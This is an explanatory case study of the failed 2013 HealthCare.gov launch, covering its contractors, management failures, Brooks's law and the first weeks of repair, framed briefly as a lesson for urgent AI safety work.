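# The 2013 HealthCare.gov rescue and what it implies for an urgent AI safety effort

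## What HealthCare.gov had to do, who built it, and what Brooks's law says

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most US states buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The federal government opened it on 1 October 2013, after three years of work by dozens of contractors, and it failed that day. For some weeks in October the site was down an estimated 60 percent of the time, according to an administration assessment cited in *Healthcare.gov* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. In mid-October a small group of outside engineers and a few technologists already in government began working with the responsible agency and its contractors. Within about two months of the launch the site could handle heavy use. By 31 March 2014, when the first enrollment period closed, 5.4 million people had chosen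 a plan through it, according to a case study by the internal auditor of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the HHS Office of Inspector General. The episode interests people who plan for AI emergencies because a company or government that discovered a dangerous fault in an AI system might have only weeks to repair it, and would have to decide whether outsiders would speed the work or slow it. Brooks's law, a well-known rule of software engineering, predicts that they would slow it. HealthCare.gov looks like an exception, although the reasons for its recovery remain in dispute.

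### What the law required, and why so many states used the federal site

The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance and helped people on low and middle incomes pay for it. It called for every state to have an insurance exchange, later renamed a marketplace, by 1 January 2014. People could use the exchange to see the available plans, learn what financial help they qualified for, and buy insurance. If a state chose not to build an exchange, the federal government had to run one for it.

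The financial help made an exchange much harder to build than an online shop. People could receive a tax credit if their income was between 100 and 400 percent of the federal poverty level and they were not eligible for other coverage such as Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. The government paid the credit in advance to the insurer, so the site had to establish an applicant's income, family size, legal status and existing coverage before it could show them the real price of a plan. HHS had launched an earlier site under the same name in July 2010, which a small team built in three months, but it only listed plans. The October 2013 site had to determine eligibility and complete the sale while the applicant waited.

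HHS leaders did not expect to run the marketplace for most of the country. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, they commonly believed in 2010 that as few as eight states would leave the job to the federal government, because states would want autonomy and federal grants would pay for their systems. But some states thought they were too small, or had too few insurers to finance an exchange from fees. Some legislatures refused to authorize one, and some states, in the words of an HHS official, "did not want to touch Obamacare"; 26 had sued over the act within a year of its passage. Federal guidance also came late, and one governor cited the lack of information as a reason for not building an exchange. HHS moved the deadline for states to decide several times, so the list of states became clear only in early 2013. GAO counts 34 states in the federal marketplace for 2014. Many accounts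 give 36, which includes Idaho and New Mexico. Those two states kept formal responsibility for their exchanges but used the federal website.

This uncertainty made the technical work harder. GAO (2014) reported that the agency ordered the core systems before it knew how many states they would cover or how many people might enroll. An HHS official told the inspector general that the functions were the same for one state or fifty, but that the expected scale shifted "many times by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold.

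### One applicant's path through the system

Suppose a worker in Texas with a modest income wanted coverage for 2014. She could read the general pages of HealthCare.gov without giving her name, but to apply she needed an account, and the government first had to confirm her identity so that strangers could not access her records. Enterprise Identity Management (EIDM), a system that also served Medicare and other government health programs, created the account and checked her identity. Applicants who could not get through EIDM could not apply, even if the rest of the site worked.

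Next she came to the Federally Facilitated Marketplace (FFM), the core of the system. In its eligibility and enrollment module she filled out an application that could run to 72 web pages, and the module stored her name, address, Social Security number, citizenship status and employer in a database.

The FFM could not confirm these details by itself. It sent queries through the Data Services Hub, a kind of switchboard between the marketplace and outside record-keepers:

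- The Social Security Administration compared her Social Security number and citizenship with its records, and checked whether they listed her as dead or in prison.
- The Department of Homeland Security checked immigration status or naturalization, generally only if Social Security could not confirm her status or she had declared that she was not a citizen.
- The Internal Revenue Service supplied tax data on income and family size.
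- Equifax, a private credit agency under contract, supplied current income and employment.
- Other agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, reported whether she had, or could get, coverage that ruled out the tax credit.

The FFM used the answers to work out whether she qualified for a tax credit, for lower deductibles and copayments, or for Medicaid. It then showed her the plans open to her, which she could filter by insurer, deductible and other features. When she chose one, the FFM sent the enrollment record through the Hub to the insurer, which returned a confirmation. Her enrollment took effect only when she paid the first month's premium. Counts of people who "selected a plan" are therefore higher than counts of people with insurance. GAO reports that, across the federal and state marketplaces, over 8 million people had selected a plan by the end of March 2014 and 6.7 million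 were paying enrollees that October.

The FFM had two other modules that consumers did not see. Insurers and state agencies used the plan management module to submit plans for approval, and the financial management module was meant to handle the government's payments to insurers.

### Who built it, and what the agency was meant to do

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs both programs, owned the site. It took over the project from a small HHS office in January 2011. CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies for the federal marketplace, according to *Federal Marketplace*, a separate review of the contracting by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Three companies were responsible for the parts that matter most to this account.

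| Part | What it did | Contractor | Start of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFM, with the site's interface and the online application | Determined eligibility, displayed plans, recorded enrollments | CGI Federal | September 2011 |
| Data Services Hub | Routed queries and enrollment records to and from agencies and insurers | QSSI | September 2011 |
| EIDM | Created accounts and verified identities | QSSI | June 2012 |
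| Hosting | Supplied computing capacity for the FFM, the Hub and other large components | Terremark | November 2012 |

CMS had to decide what the marketplace should do, write requirements that developers could build from, and supervise the companies. Someone also had to act as systems integrator, responsible for making the parts built by different contractors work together. An integrator makes sure that each team knows the others' schedules and needs, and that a change to the Hub, for example, does not break the FFM. Several officials and outside bodies advised CMS to hire one. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that CMS kept the role for itself but neither defined it sufficiently nor carried it out.

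A CMS official told the inspector general that the agency regarded CGI Federal as the project's integrator, but the company said it had never seen itself that way (The Washington Times, 2015). CMS hired an integrator, QSSI, only after the launch. Until then, responsibility for a fault at the boundary between two contractors' systems was open to dispute, and an applicant's path crossed those boundaries several times.

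### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks based his law on his years managing IBM's Operating System/360, one of the largest software projects of the 1960s. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) states the law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The title refers to the habit of estimating work in man-months, as if twelve people working for one month could replace one person working for twelve. Brooks agreed that the two cost the same, but not that they necessarily make the same progress. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and don't need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton.

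Software departs from this condition in three ways. Some work is impossible to divide because each step depends on the one before; Brooks's comparison is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women one assigns to it, and he thought much debugging had the same character. Newcomers also have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan. Brooks's word for this is training, and engineers now usually speak of ramp-up time, the period in which a newcomer takes more help than he or she gives. Each new person needs it, so the cost rises in proportion to their number. Finally, people whose work interlocks must coordinate. In a group of *n* people each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of channels is

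*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Five people have 10 channels and ten people have 45. Doubling the team has multiplied the channels by four and a half.

Brooks drew the combined effect as a curve, and his description amounts to a simple equation. Let *W* be the work to be done in person-weeks, *a* the weeks of training per person, and *c* the person-weeks of coordination per pair. Total effort is *W* + *an* + *cn*(*n* − 1)/2, and dividing by *n* gives the time the team needs:

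*T*(*n*) = *W*/*n* + *a* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2.

With invented values of 100 for *W*, 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *c*, five people need 22 weeks, ten need a little over 13, and twenty need a little under 11. Forty people need exactly as long as ten, because the added coordination takes as much time as the extra people save.

That equation describes a team that starts together. Adding people late is worse, because the few who already know the system have to train them. In Brooks's own example, three people have four months to finish a task of 12 person-months, and they take two months to reach the first monthly checkpoint. If only that first stretch was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain for the last two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the three veterans spends the third month training them while the other two make progress, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people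 in the final month. Redividing the work among five people also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The project ends as late as it would have with nobody added. Brooks preferred to set a realistic new date or cut the task, and where delay is very costly he thought that only cutting was feasible. HealthCare.gov added staff in August 2013, weeks before a fixed deadline, which is the kind of situation he had in mind.

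Brooks prefaced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", and the formula for channels assumes that everyone must coordinate with everyone else. Two groups of five with a single contact between them have 21 channels, against 45 for one group of ten. Brooks wrote that the largest useful number of people depends on the number of independent subtasks. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) withdrew his earlier view that all programmers should see all of a project's material, and agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that each team should show the others only a defined interface to its module. On paper, HealthCare.gov had such a division, with the FFM, the Hub and EIDM as separate modules. But dividing the work this way reduces communication only if the interfaces work, and CMS had left it unclear who was responsible for them.

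Brooks also reported on about half a dozen cases in which companies moved a project from one laboratory to another, none of which succeeded. The new team in effect started over every time, even when it had good documentation and some of the original people. His sample is small and comes from his own experience, but it is evidence against any rescue plan that replaces the people who know a system. The outside engineers at HealthCare.gov worked alongside the contractors instead of replacing them.

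### What a site reliability engineer does

Brooks's argument is about building software, but by October 2013 HealthCare.gov was also a running service. Some of the outside engineers came from site reliability engineering, where software engineers are responsible for keeping large systems working dependably. Google introduced the job title "site reliability engineer" in the early 2000s.

The engineer first chooses a few measures of what users experience, such as response time and the error rate (the share of requests that fail), and sets up monitoring that tracks them continuously on a shared display. When a measure crosses a set limit, an alert goes to whoever is on duty. During an outage, the engineer first tries to restore service, for instance by undoing the latest change, adding servers or making some users wait, and then looks for the underlying cause. Afterwards, the team writes an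 account of what happened and changes the system to prevent the same failure from happening again. In quieter periods, the engineer forecasts demand, tests the system under heavy load, and helps judge whether a batch of changes is safe to put on the live site.

The standard for this work is a target for uptime, the share of time a site is working. A target of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, while a site that is down 60 percent of the time loses about 100 hours in a week. Any target is harder to meet when systems depend on one another. If an application needs five systems at once, and each works 99 percent of the time and fails independently, the application succeeds only about 95 percent of the time. Someone therefore has to monitor the whole chain of systems. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that several parties monitored different aspects of HealthCare.gov's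 performance without communicating with each other, and that there was almost no planning for breakdowns before the launch.

Engineers with this training already know how large websites tend to fail and what to measure first, which may considerably shorten the time they need to learn an unfamiliar service. They still need the people who wrote the code to tell them which changes are safe.

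## How the project went wrong before launch, March 2010 to July 2013

In January 2011 HHS gave the project to CMS, which had money and long experience with large programs, but the move separated the people who wrote the marketplace's rules from the people who had to build it. The fullest account of what followed is a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Its staff interviewed 86 officials, contractors and others and searched about 2.5 million documents. They chose whom to interview, and CMS supplied the documents in response to their search terms. The interviews took place after the failed launch, so claims about who foresaw what deserve some caution. Emails, status reports and consultants' findings from the time are better evidence, and there are many of them.

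### The leadership gap

HHS had set up its first marketplace office in April 2010, inside the Secretary's office. The staff spent most of their ten months there writing regulations and worrying about whether insurers would take part. Few were technical, and the office had no contracting department. CMS had technical and contracting staff. HHS also needed CMS's money, because it had passed more than half of a $1 billion implementation fund to the Internal Revenue Service and other departments.

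CMS then split the newcomers, sending policy staff to a new Center for Consumer Information and Insurance Oversight (CCIIO) and technical staff to the existing Office of Information Services. Other offices handled contracts, the budget and communication with the public. The technical staff assigned to the marketplace worked in Bethesda, Maryland, as did CCIIO, but they reported to managers on the CMS campus in Baltimore, a 45-minute drive away. The two groups met regularly in 2011 and 2012. Even so, when the HHS Office of Inspector General later asked them about each other's work, they gave very different descriptions, and some could not say who was responsible for critical tasks.

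Nobody below the CMS Administrator, who also ran Medicare and Medicaid, was responsible for the whole project. Several staff who were asked who had led it named vacant positions, and between them they named four different divisions. In late 2011 the White House's chief information officer told HHS and CMS that leadership was fragmented and that they should appoint a chief executive. CMS gave the job to its chief operating officer in early 2013 but did not announce the appointment or define the duties. Staff later recalled that "the group sort of knew." The officer still had to run the rest of the agency's operations and had no deputy until November 2013.

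Turnover made matters worse. Of 45 director and deputy posts, 30 were vacant at some point in the five years that the inspector general studied, and one post was held by seven different people. The White House followed the work closely. The Administrator found this helpful, particularly on policy, but some staff thought it slowed small decisions. Their emails show frustration over a discussion of whether official documents should use the term "nationwide health insurance" or just "health insurance".

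The HHS Office of Inspector General considers the lack of a leader the most critical failing, and suggests that clear leadership alone might have corrected many of the others. That can't be tested, and several CMS staff who joined after the launch thought the project's difficulty was as much to blame as its management. But a single leader could at least have ended the arguments over what the site should do, which went on into 2013.

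### Requirements that kept changing

Programmers work from requirements, written statements of what a system must do. When CMS ordered the FFM, the core of the marketplace, in September 2011, many of its requirements were unwritten because the regulations behind them were unfinished. A Supreme Court case over the mandate to buy insurance added to the delay. One contractor recalled that regulations "slowed to a trickle" until the court upheld the mandate in June 2012.

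CGI Federal had proposed building the FFM with agile development, a method meant to cope with such gaps. Programmers work in short sprints, often of two weeks, and each sprint produces a working piece that the customer can test. They can start on the settled parts while the customer decides the rest. But the requirements for a sprint have to stay the same until it ends, and CGI Federal's managers said that CMS often had not defined them at the start and changed them along the way. Some early pieces also depended on later decisions. GAO found that CMS had little experience with the method, and the agency's review process still called for approvals at fixed stages.

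A Change Control Board was supposed to approve any change that could affect cost, scope or schedule, but it frequently cancelled its meetings. Developers had to submit changes before they could begin the next sprint, so the board's delays held up daily programming, and staff and contractors sometimes bypassed it. Some changes were large. According to CGI Federal, after months of work on the user interface, CMS redesigned it to match another part of the system. CMS also decided late whether one family member or all of them would have to prove their identity. It finalized the application form on 30 April 2013, five months before launch.

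The delays reduced the time left for testing. CMS moved the final review of the FFM's design from June 2012 to March 2013, and the check on whether the system was ready to operate from March to September 2013. In contract documents from March 2013, CMS estimated that 65 percent of the FFM and 75 percent of the Hub would be ready by September.

CMS ordered the Hub in the same month as the FFM and under the same type of contract, but for the Hub, CMS had already built a prototype and could give the contractor, QSSI, a clear technical framework. CMS officials told GAO that the Hub generally worked as intended at launch. This supports the view that unstable requirements caused many of the FFM's problems, although the Hub was also technically easier to build.

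### The MarkLogic database

CGI Federal's proposal combined a relational database with a "NoSQL" database, but did not name a NoSQL product. A relational database, such as Oracle's, stores data in linked tables, and most developers know how to use one. A NoSQL database of the kind CMS chose stores documents instead. It can be easier to expand as data and users increase, but in 2011 fewer developers had worked with one.

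In November and December 2011 CGI Federal met the database vendor MarkLogic, and afterwards told CMS that it was worried about using MarkLogic's product. CMS chose MarkLogic anyway, in a letter of 3 January 2012. That month CGI Federal warned that it could not bring as much expertise to MarkLogic as it had in traditional databases, that this could delay the FFM, and that CMS should prepare a contingency plan. It repeated its concerns in February.

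CMS gave the order in a technical direction letter, which clarifies work within an existing contract and cannot change the cost. CGI Federal later argued that a formal change order would have made both sides examine the consequences first. In the letter, CMS also told CGI Federal to get staff from MarkLogic. The company hired some trained people and took on MarkLogic as a subcontractor, but staff at CMS and MarkLogic told the HHS Office of Inspector General that CGI Federal never had enough experts to configure the database and connect it to the rest of the system. Both CMS and CGI Federal said the database caused problems until the end of the build.

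QSSI used MarkLogic for the Hub, hired enough specialists, and did not report the same trouble, so the product itself was probably not the main problem. CMS had imposed it on a team that had said it lacked the people for it. The choice would also slow any later rescue, because fewer outsiders would know the database and newcomers would need longer to get up to speed.

### Generated code

CGI Federal also relied on model-driven architecture, in which developers describe a system in models and software generates code from them. This can save time and reduce human error when used alongside handwritten code. The company called the technique its "bread and butter", and CMS approved it in the contract.

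The CMS official who monitored CGI Federal's technical progress later named generated code as one of the biggest causes of the coding problems. The official estimated that it made up 60 to 70 percent of the build, perhaps too much, and said that CGI Federal had neither built it well nor coordinated it properly with the company's handwritten code. Generated code is also hard to change late, because programmers must either alter the model and generate the code again, which can disturb other parts, or edit by hand code that no person wrote. This might have mattered little if the requirements had been settled, but CMS was still changing them in the last months, when the official found the code hardest to modify. The estimate and the diagnosis come from this one official, who was also responsible for overseeing the work.

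### The contracts and what they cost

The number of contracts is uncertain. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 60 in its review of contract planning. A later audit by the same office covered the 20 most critical, according to Nextgov's *IG Cites Lax Oversight of HealthCare.gov Contractors* (2015), and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that these came from a total of 62. GAO also counted 62 contracts and task orders up to March 2014. Some of the work served other CMS programs too, so any total depends on which contracts are included.

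CMS placed 55 of the 60 as orders under contracts it already had. For about 20, it asked only one vendor for a proposal, Federal Times reported. The order for the FFM was open to 16 companies that had qualified in 2007. Four submitted proposals, and CMS judged only CGI Federal's technically acceptable. GAO found this approach reasonable because an open competition would have taken longer, but it criticized CMS for skipping the written acquisition strategy that HHS requires for major computer projects. The strategy would have had to describe the project's risks and how CMS planned to manage them. CMS officials said they did not prepare such strategies for any of their major systems.

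The FFM contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, so CMS paid the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee agreed in advance. Federal rules permit this when nobody can specify the work well enough to set a price, as was the case here. CMS could make CGI Federal redo faulty work for no additional fee, but it still had to pay for the labor. The fee was roughly 6 percent of the contract, so if a repair cost $100,000, CMS would owe the $100,000 and could refuse only about $6,000 in fee. Even that was hard to withhold, because officials could not easily separate repairs from other programming. CMS ultimately paid $12.5 million in fee and declined to pay about $267,000.

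GAO accepted that the contract type may have been a reasonable choice but said it called for closer supervision, which CMS did not provide. Each contractor had to supply a plan for checking the quality of its work. CMS staff found a copy only in June 2014, and officials knew of no one who had used it. Only a contracting officer may change a federal contract, but about 40 times other CMS staff told contractors to do extra work, worth over $30 million in total, without that officer's knowledge. CMS discovered the problem in November 2012, after a newly assigned official noticed that CGI Federal's reports did not show how fast it was spending money and asked for the figures. CMS decided that the work was necessary and added almost $28 million to the contract in April 2013.

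Costs grew on every measure. The inspector general tracked the contracts' estimated value, while GAO tracked obligations, the money CMS had legally committed.

| Work | Measure | Start | Early 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six key contracts | Estimated value (HHS Office of Inspector General) | $464 million | $824 million |
| FFM (CGI Federal) | Estimated value (HHS Office of Inspector General) | $58 million | $207 million |
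| FFM (CGI Federal) | Obligations (GAO) | $55.7 million | $209.6 million |
| Hub (QSSI) | Estimated value (HHS Office of Inspector General) | $69 million | $180 million |
| Hub (QSSI) | Obligations (GAO) | $29.9 million | $84.5 million |

Not all of this was waste. CMS knew from the start that it would add requirements, and CGI Federal said that about $60 million went to hardware and software that CMS had expected another contractor to provide. But some of the money paid for repeated work. The largest single addition to the FFM, $58 million in September 2013, mostly paid for more time to finish work CMS had already ordered. CMS replaced CGI Federal in January 2014.

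### Eighteen warnings

Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 documented warnings about the build, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. All were detailed and formally sent to senior leaders or project managers. By January 2013, the most common advice was to put one person or body in charge and to stop revising policy.

The warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. TurningPoint Global Solutions, a firm hired by CMS to assess progress, delivered 11 technical reports from September 2012 onward. In February 2013 it found a high number of coding defects in the FFM, and in April it listed poor planning for the site's capacity among the ten greatest risks. CMS showed these reports only to technical staff, such as the deputy chief information officer. McKinsey, a consulting firm that the HHS Secretary brought in early in 2013, criticized the project's management and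 recommended a single leader. Its findings went only to senior officials such as the Administrator. The deputy chief information officer, the chief technician on the build, said that technical staff did not know of them.

Some warnings went directly to senior officials, so poor circulation was not the whole problem. Between June and October 2012, a technical adviser sent the Administrator and the heads of CCIIO six reports that described the problems in explicit detail. CGI Federal had been writing in its weekly reports since February 2012 that late requirements were delaying the work. Its managers later said they should have gone directly to the Administrator instead of keeping to the usual chain of command.

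Officials told investigators that bad reports had become too common to cause alarm, and that non-technical managers could not judge how serious the defects were. The correspondence also suggests that many technical staff believed they would succeed in the end and saw little use in worrying their superiors. CMS's past rescues of troubled programs may have encouraged them. The number 18 proves little by itself, since large projects that end well also attract criticism. The repeated advice from separate reviewers is more telling, as is CMS's response to it. CMS acted on the advice halfway, as with the unannounced appointment of its chief operating officer, or late, as with the systems integrator it hired in October 2013.

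People outside the project were given a more confident account. When GAO reported in June 2013 that the shifting scope of the work suggested possible trouble ahead, HHS replied that marketplaces would be open and functioning in every state on 1 October.

### The account tool fails

In May 2013 CMS asked CGI Federal to add a feature called Account Lite, which would let people create accounts before enrollment began. CMS wanted it by 1 July. It was fairly simple compared with the rest of the site, but two months was a short time to build it. CGI Federal missed the date and asked CMS's technical staff for help. A week after the deadline, the Office of Information Services had found 105 defects. The official timeline lists a failed launch on 30 July.

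Account Lite alarmed the policy, technical and communications offices in a way that written warnings had not. One CCIIO official recalled thinking, "If they couldn't even deliver Account Lite, where were we on the build?" Early tests of the enrollment process in June and July were no better. CMS officials told GAO about blank pages, time-outs and inconsistent error handling. GAO puts the total at more than 100 defects, which may overlap with the 105. CGI Federal responded that the code reflected requirements that were still changing, and that it improved the system quickly once they settled after October.

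By 26 July the technical managers had begun asking other CMS divisions for staff. "You know it has to be bad if I am requesting help," one manager said.

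## Doubling the staff, the launch and the first failed repairs, August to mid-October 2013

In August 2013, two months before launch, CMS responded to its technical managers' requests for help by temporarily moving 60 people from other projects to the marketplace, 39 from the Office of Information Services and 21 from elsewhere in the agency. They joined 51 people already there, so the CMS team grew by 117 percent, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, gives reason to doubt that so many newcomers could help in the time left.

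### Sixty newcomers and 51 veterans

Some people on the project had the same doubt. They told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the system took so long to learn that adding people by then seemed pointless, and that they felt embarrassed to "add others into a mess." In September, more staff from several agencies and contractors filled CGI Federal's offices and CMS's technical offices, including support staff from software vendors and CMS technicians who knew nothing about the program. The inspector general judged that these newcomers were poorly prepared to contribute quickly.

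Most of this testimony dates from after the failure, but CMS's findings from an August visit to CGI Federal support it. The developers kept few records of their code changes. They altered parts of the system without checking the effect on other parts, sometimes worked from outdated versions, and caused defects that took weeks to trace. Newcomers couldn't learn such a system by reading about it, so they had to ask the people who already knew it, and those people were trying to finish the site.

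In Brooks's example, one experienced worker spends a month training two new ones. At that rate, 60 newcomers would have occupied 30 of the 51 veterans for one of the two remaining months.

His formula for communication channels gives an even larger increase. A team of 51 has 51 × 50/2 = 1,275 possible pairs, and a team of 111 has 111 × 110/2 = 6,105, so slightly more than doubling the team increased the number of channels almost fivefold. Of the 4,830 new channels, 3,060 linked a newcomer to a veteran and 1,770 linked two newcomers.

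These figures overstate the real load, because nobody on such a project talks to all 110 colleagues. Someone checking insurers' plan data has little reason to call someone testing the login system. Three separate groups of 37, with a single contact between each pair of groups, would have had only 2,001 channels. The figures also leave out the contractors' staff, who wrote the code. Including them would raise the totals but make the August increase proportionally smaller. If 200 contractor staff (an invented number) had been on the project throughout, the number of channels would have grown by about half, from 31,375 to 48,205.

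Adding staff in August was not enough, because it came late and CMS did not change how it ran the project. The site's failure does not prove that the extra people did harm. Developers and testers said in the last weeks before the launch that they were months behind, and the launch might have gone just as badly, or worse, with 51 people.

### What CMS cut, and what it did not test

In mid-August CMS also began to reduce the work, which Brooks preferred to adding people. Its officials met to decide the minimum the site needed on 1 October, and worked with CGI Federal on a list of "minimum essential capabilities." Some technical staff wondered whether to scrap everything and start again. The deputy chief information officer demanded that CGI Federal produce a plan for the last 40 days, "however thin it is." In the end CMS kept the functions for taking an application, determining eligibility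 and letting the applicant select a plan, and put off much of the rest.

| Function postponed | Purpose | When it became available |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-language site | Let Spanish speakers apply online | Early December 2013, after CMS had promised 15 October |
| SHOP, the small-business site | Let firms with up to 50 workers buy coverage | November 2014, after CMS had promised November 2013 |
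| "Anonymous shopper" | Show plans and estimated premiums without a full application | A limited substitute in October 2013 |
| Automatic resolution of mismatches | Settle differences between an application and federal records | After February 2014 |

The HHS Office of Inspector General found from project documents that CMS had not planned to make these reductions so late or so deep, though one CMS official later called them normal for a launch of this size. CMS told the Administrator about the Spanish site on 3 September and announced the SHOP delay on 26 September, so developers had little time to benefit from the smaller scope.

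CMS's leaders never formally discussed postponing the launch. Some staff and contractors wrongly believed that the law set the 1 October launch date, but it required only that coverage begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the act. CGI Federal did not ask for more time because it expected a refusal. CMS did have a precedent for a delay, having opened the website for Medicare's prescription drug benefit three weeks late.

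Because the launch date was fixed, CMS cut testing time. The parts of the system arrived too late to put together, so CMS never completed an end-to-end test, which would have taken a simulated customer from creating an account to the insurer's receipt of the enrollment. Insurers complained that the software they were supposed to test was incomplete and that the test computers were often unavailable. One CMS technical official regarded the launch as a test and expected to fix problems afterwards, as the agency had done with the drug benefit.

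Security testing was also incomplete. Under federal guidelines, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate before a system opens, accepting responsibility for its risks. The Hub and EIDM, the account system, had full three-year authorizations. But on 24 September CMS's chief information security officer warned that the FFM did not reasonably meet the agency's requirements. Three days later the Administrator signed a six-month interim authorization, which the chief information officer would normally have signed. Its conditions included more security testing and continuous monitoring. CMS completed the additional testing in December and issued a full one-year authorization in March 2014.

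On 26 September CMS officials ran a limited performance test at CGI Federal's offices and found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than CMS had planned. They drove straight to Terremark, the hosting contractor, and asked it to double the site's computing capacity within 72 hours, which would leave at least a day for testing. Terremark rented planes, diverted equipment meant for other customers, and more than doubled the capacity. On 29 September testers reported that the site could support substantially more users. A CMS technical official told the Administrator and the White House that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

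The extra computers fixed only part of the problem, because the code needed more computing power than CMS had expected. After the launch, CMS discovered that the software sometimes queried the FFM's database over 100 times for an operation that should have taken one or two queries. One staff member estimated that the records it retrieved were ten times the ideal size. By those figures, such an operation moved at least 500 times as much data as necessary, and doubling the hardware could not make up for that.

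### Launch day

EIDM suffered outages on 29 September, and its contractors expected more. That day the Administrator emailed the US chief technology officer, Todd Park, that the site would be ready. When the site opened at midnight on 1 October, EIDM contractor staff saw their screens turn red, and outages began within two hours. About 250,000 people tried to use the site at once. Park told the public that this was five times the number expected. By the end of the day, six people had submitted an application and selected a plan.

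The count of six also appears in notes from the war-room meetings that CCIIO (2013), CMS's marketplace policy office, held once or twice a day. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, released 175 pages of them that November. He highlighted embarrassing passages in the committee's announcement, *Oversight Committee Releases October HealthCare.gov Administration "War Room" Notes* (2013), but the full notes also cover repairs that worked. They are less reliable on technical causes, since policy staff were often passing on what engineers had told them. But staff wrote them at the time, not to defend a decision afterwards.

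According to the notes, people had finished 957 applications by the afternoon of 1 October, so login failures alone cannot explain why there were only six plan selections. Plan selections had reached 248 by the end of 2 October. CBS News compared these figures with the government's public claim of 4.7 million unique visits in the first 24 hours.

Officials did not know how many users the site could hold. Someone in the CCIIO meeting on the morning of 1 October had heard that the capacity was 100,000 and that 150,000 people were on the site. *Obama's Trauma Team*, by the journalist Brill (2014), reports that Park told a newspaper five days later that the capacity was 50,000. A member of the team that later repaired the site told Brill that the true capacity at the time was "maybe a few thousand users." With estimates so far apart, the figure of 250,000 visitors also deserves some caution.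 But if the team member was right, the site would have failed even with far fewer visitors.

### The account system

The first obstacle for most people was EIDM, which one CMS official compared to a one-lane ramp onto a major highway. QSSI, which had built it, later said it had not known that all visitors would have to enter this way. It had expected people to view plans without an account through the anonymous shopper tool, and blamed the tool's postponement for some of the traffic. CMS officials replied that the tool would have required an account anyway. Whoever is right, CMS and QSSI had different ideas of how people would enter the site, and an end-to-end test would probably have exposed this.

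CMS and its contractors first responded by adding servers, some on 1 October and more overnight. On the afternoon of 2 October an estimated 40,000 people were in the "waiting room", a page that held visitors back when the system was full. By the next day staff suspected the software's configuration. On 4 October they identified a bottleneck in the identity check, which the credit company Experian ran, and said extra servers had not relieved it. A deeper repair on 8 October kept the whole site closed longer than planned. A day later about 60 percent of applicants were getting in without waiting, compared with 5 to 10 percent the previous week. Staff attributed the improvement to additional servers, but a further fix to the system was still several days away.

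CMS also told CGI Federal to build a second entrance in case QSSI failed to repair the first. This took programmers away from fixing other faults, but an HHS technical adviser thought it a reasonable precaution because so much depended on the entrance and EIDM's prospects were doubtful.

Programmers also had to enter the site through EIDM, so they could not easily reach and diagnose the parts behind it. A CMS technical official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the FFM was the bigger problem, but that the team could not see how big until it had got past the trouble with EIDM. CCIIO staff had warned on 4 October that errors would increase as more people got in.

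On 8 October, every applicant whose immigration status Homeland Security had to check was failing at that step. On 9 October, CCIIO staff learned that the system had skipped required steps, such as income or citizenship, in about 30 percent of 70,000 submitted applications. Those applicants could not continue without the missing steps, and they could not go back to complete them. Nobody had seen this fault in testing. By 11 October, with many login errors fixed, attention had turned to "red box" errors, after which the site stopped saving what the applicant entered. Some people also received a tax credit of zero because the system had failed to find the plan it used to calculate the credit.

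### Two weeks of uncoordinated repair

Within days of the launch, CMS sent more CMS and contractor staff to CGI Federal's command center in Herndon, Virginia. QSSI ran a separate command center in Columbia, Maryland. Each contractor monitored its own system and could not see the others'. The Herndon center was supposed to be the main one, but the teams responsible for the Hub, EIDM and the data centers worked elsewhere. No leader or team had both a view of the whole system and the power to act on it. CMS and the contractors kept adding people before and after the launch, but nobody was responsible for coordinating them.

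QSSI counted the enrollment records that arrived at the Hub on their way to insurers, but as of 9 October nobody was comparing that count with the number the FFM had sent. Records that never left the FFM therefore went undetected. Some that did arrive were duplicates, which made the enrollment count too high. On 11 October CCIIO staff heard that about 1,000 records, some 15 percent of the early ones, had not reached insurers. The House Oversight Committee highlighted an 8 October remark that staff had "no cumulative insight" into such failures because they received only daily reports.

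The federal government shut down on the morning of the launch and stayed closed for 16 days. Staffing in CCIIO, the Office of Information Services and CMS's communications office fell to about a third of its usual level, and in some groups to nearly a tenth. CMS had to recall its caseworkers, and the two people who ran a regular call with insurers were on furlough. The shutdown probably undid part of the August staff increase just when CMS needed those people. Contractors kept working but said that the absence of CMS staff and the general disruption slowed them down. The shutdown can't explain the site's failure, which began within hours of the opening.

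Paper applications did not avoid the website's problems, because staff at Serco, the company that processed them, had to type each form into the same failing online system that the public used. Serco had 1,800 employees on the job by 16 October and planned to have 3,800 by December, but more typists could not speed up work held up by the software. By 16 October, its staff had about 3,000 applications in hand and had successfully entered 81.

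Brill's claim that the people in charge were making no improvements in this period "except by chance" is too harsh, because staff did find and fix some faults. On 1 October, the system was wrongly rejecting most applicants for Medicaid and the related children's program because of where they lived. Staff traced the fault to four of six servers that held the wrong data, and corrected it for new applications by the next day. They also cleared many of the login errors by 11 October. But a CCIIO note on 7 October about a weekend of many releases (batches of changes put onto the live site) adds only that "hopefully it will work out." Without measurements across the whole system, the teams could not rank the faults by how many people they stopped, or tell whether a release had helped overall.

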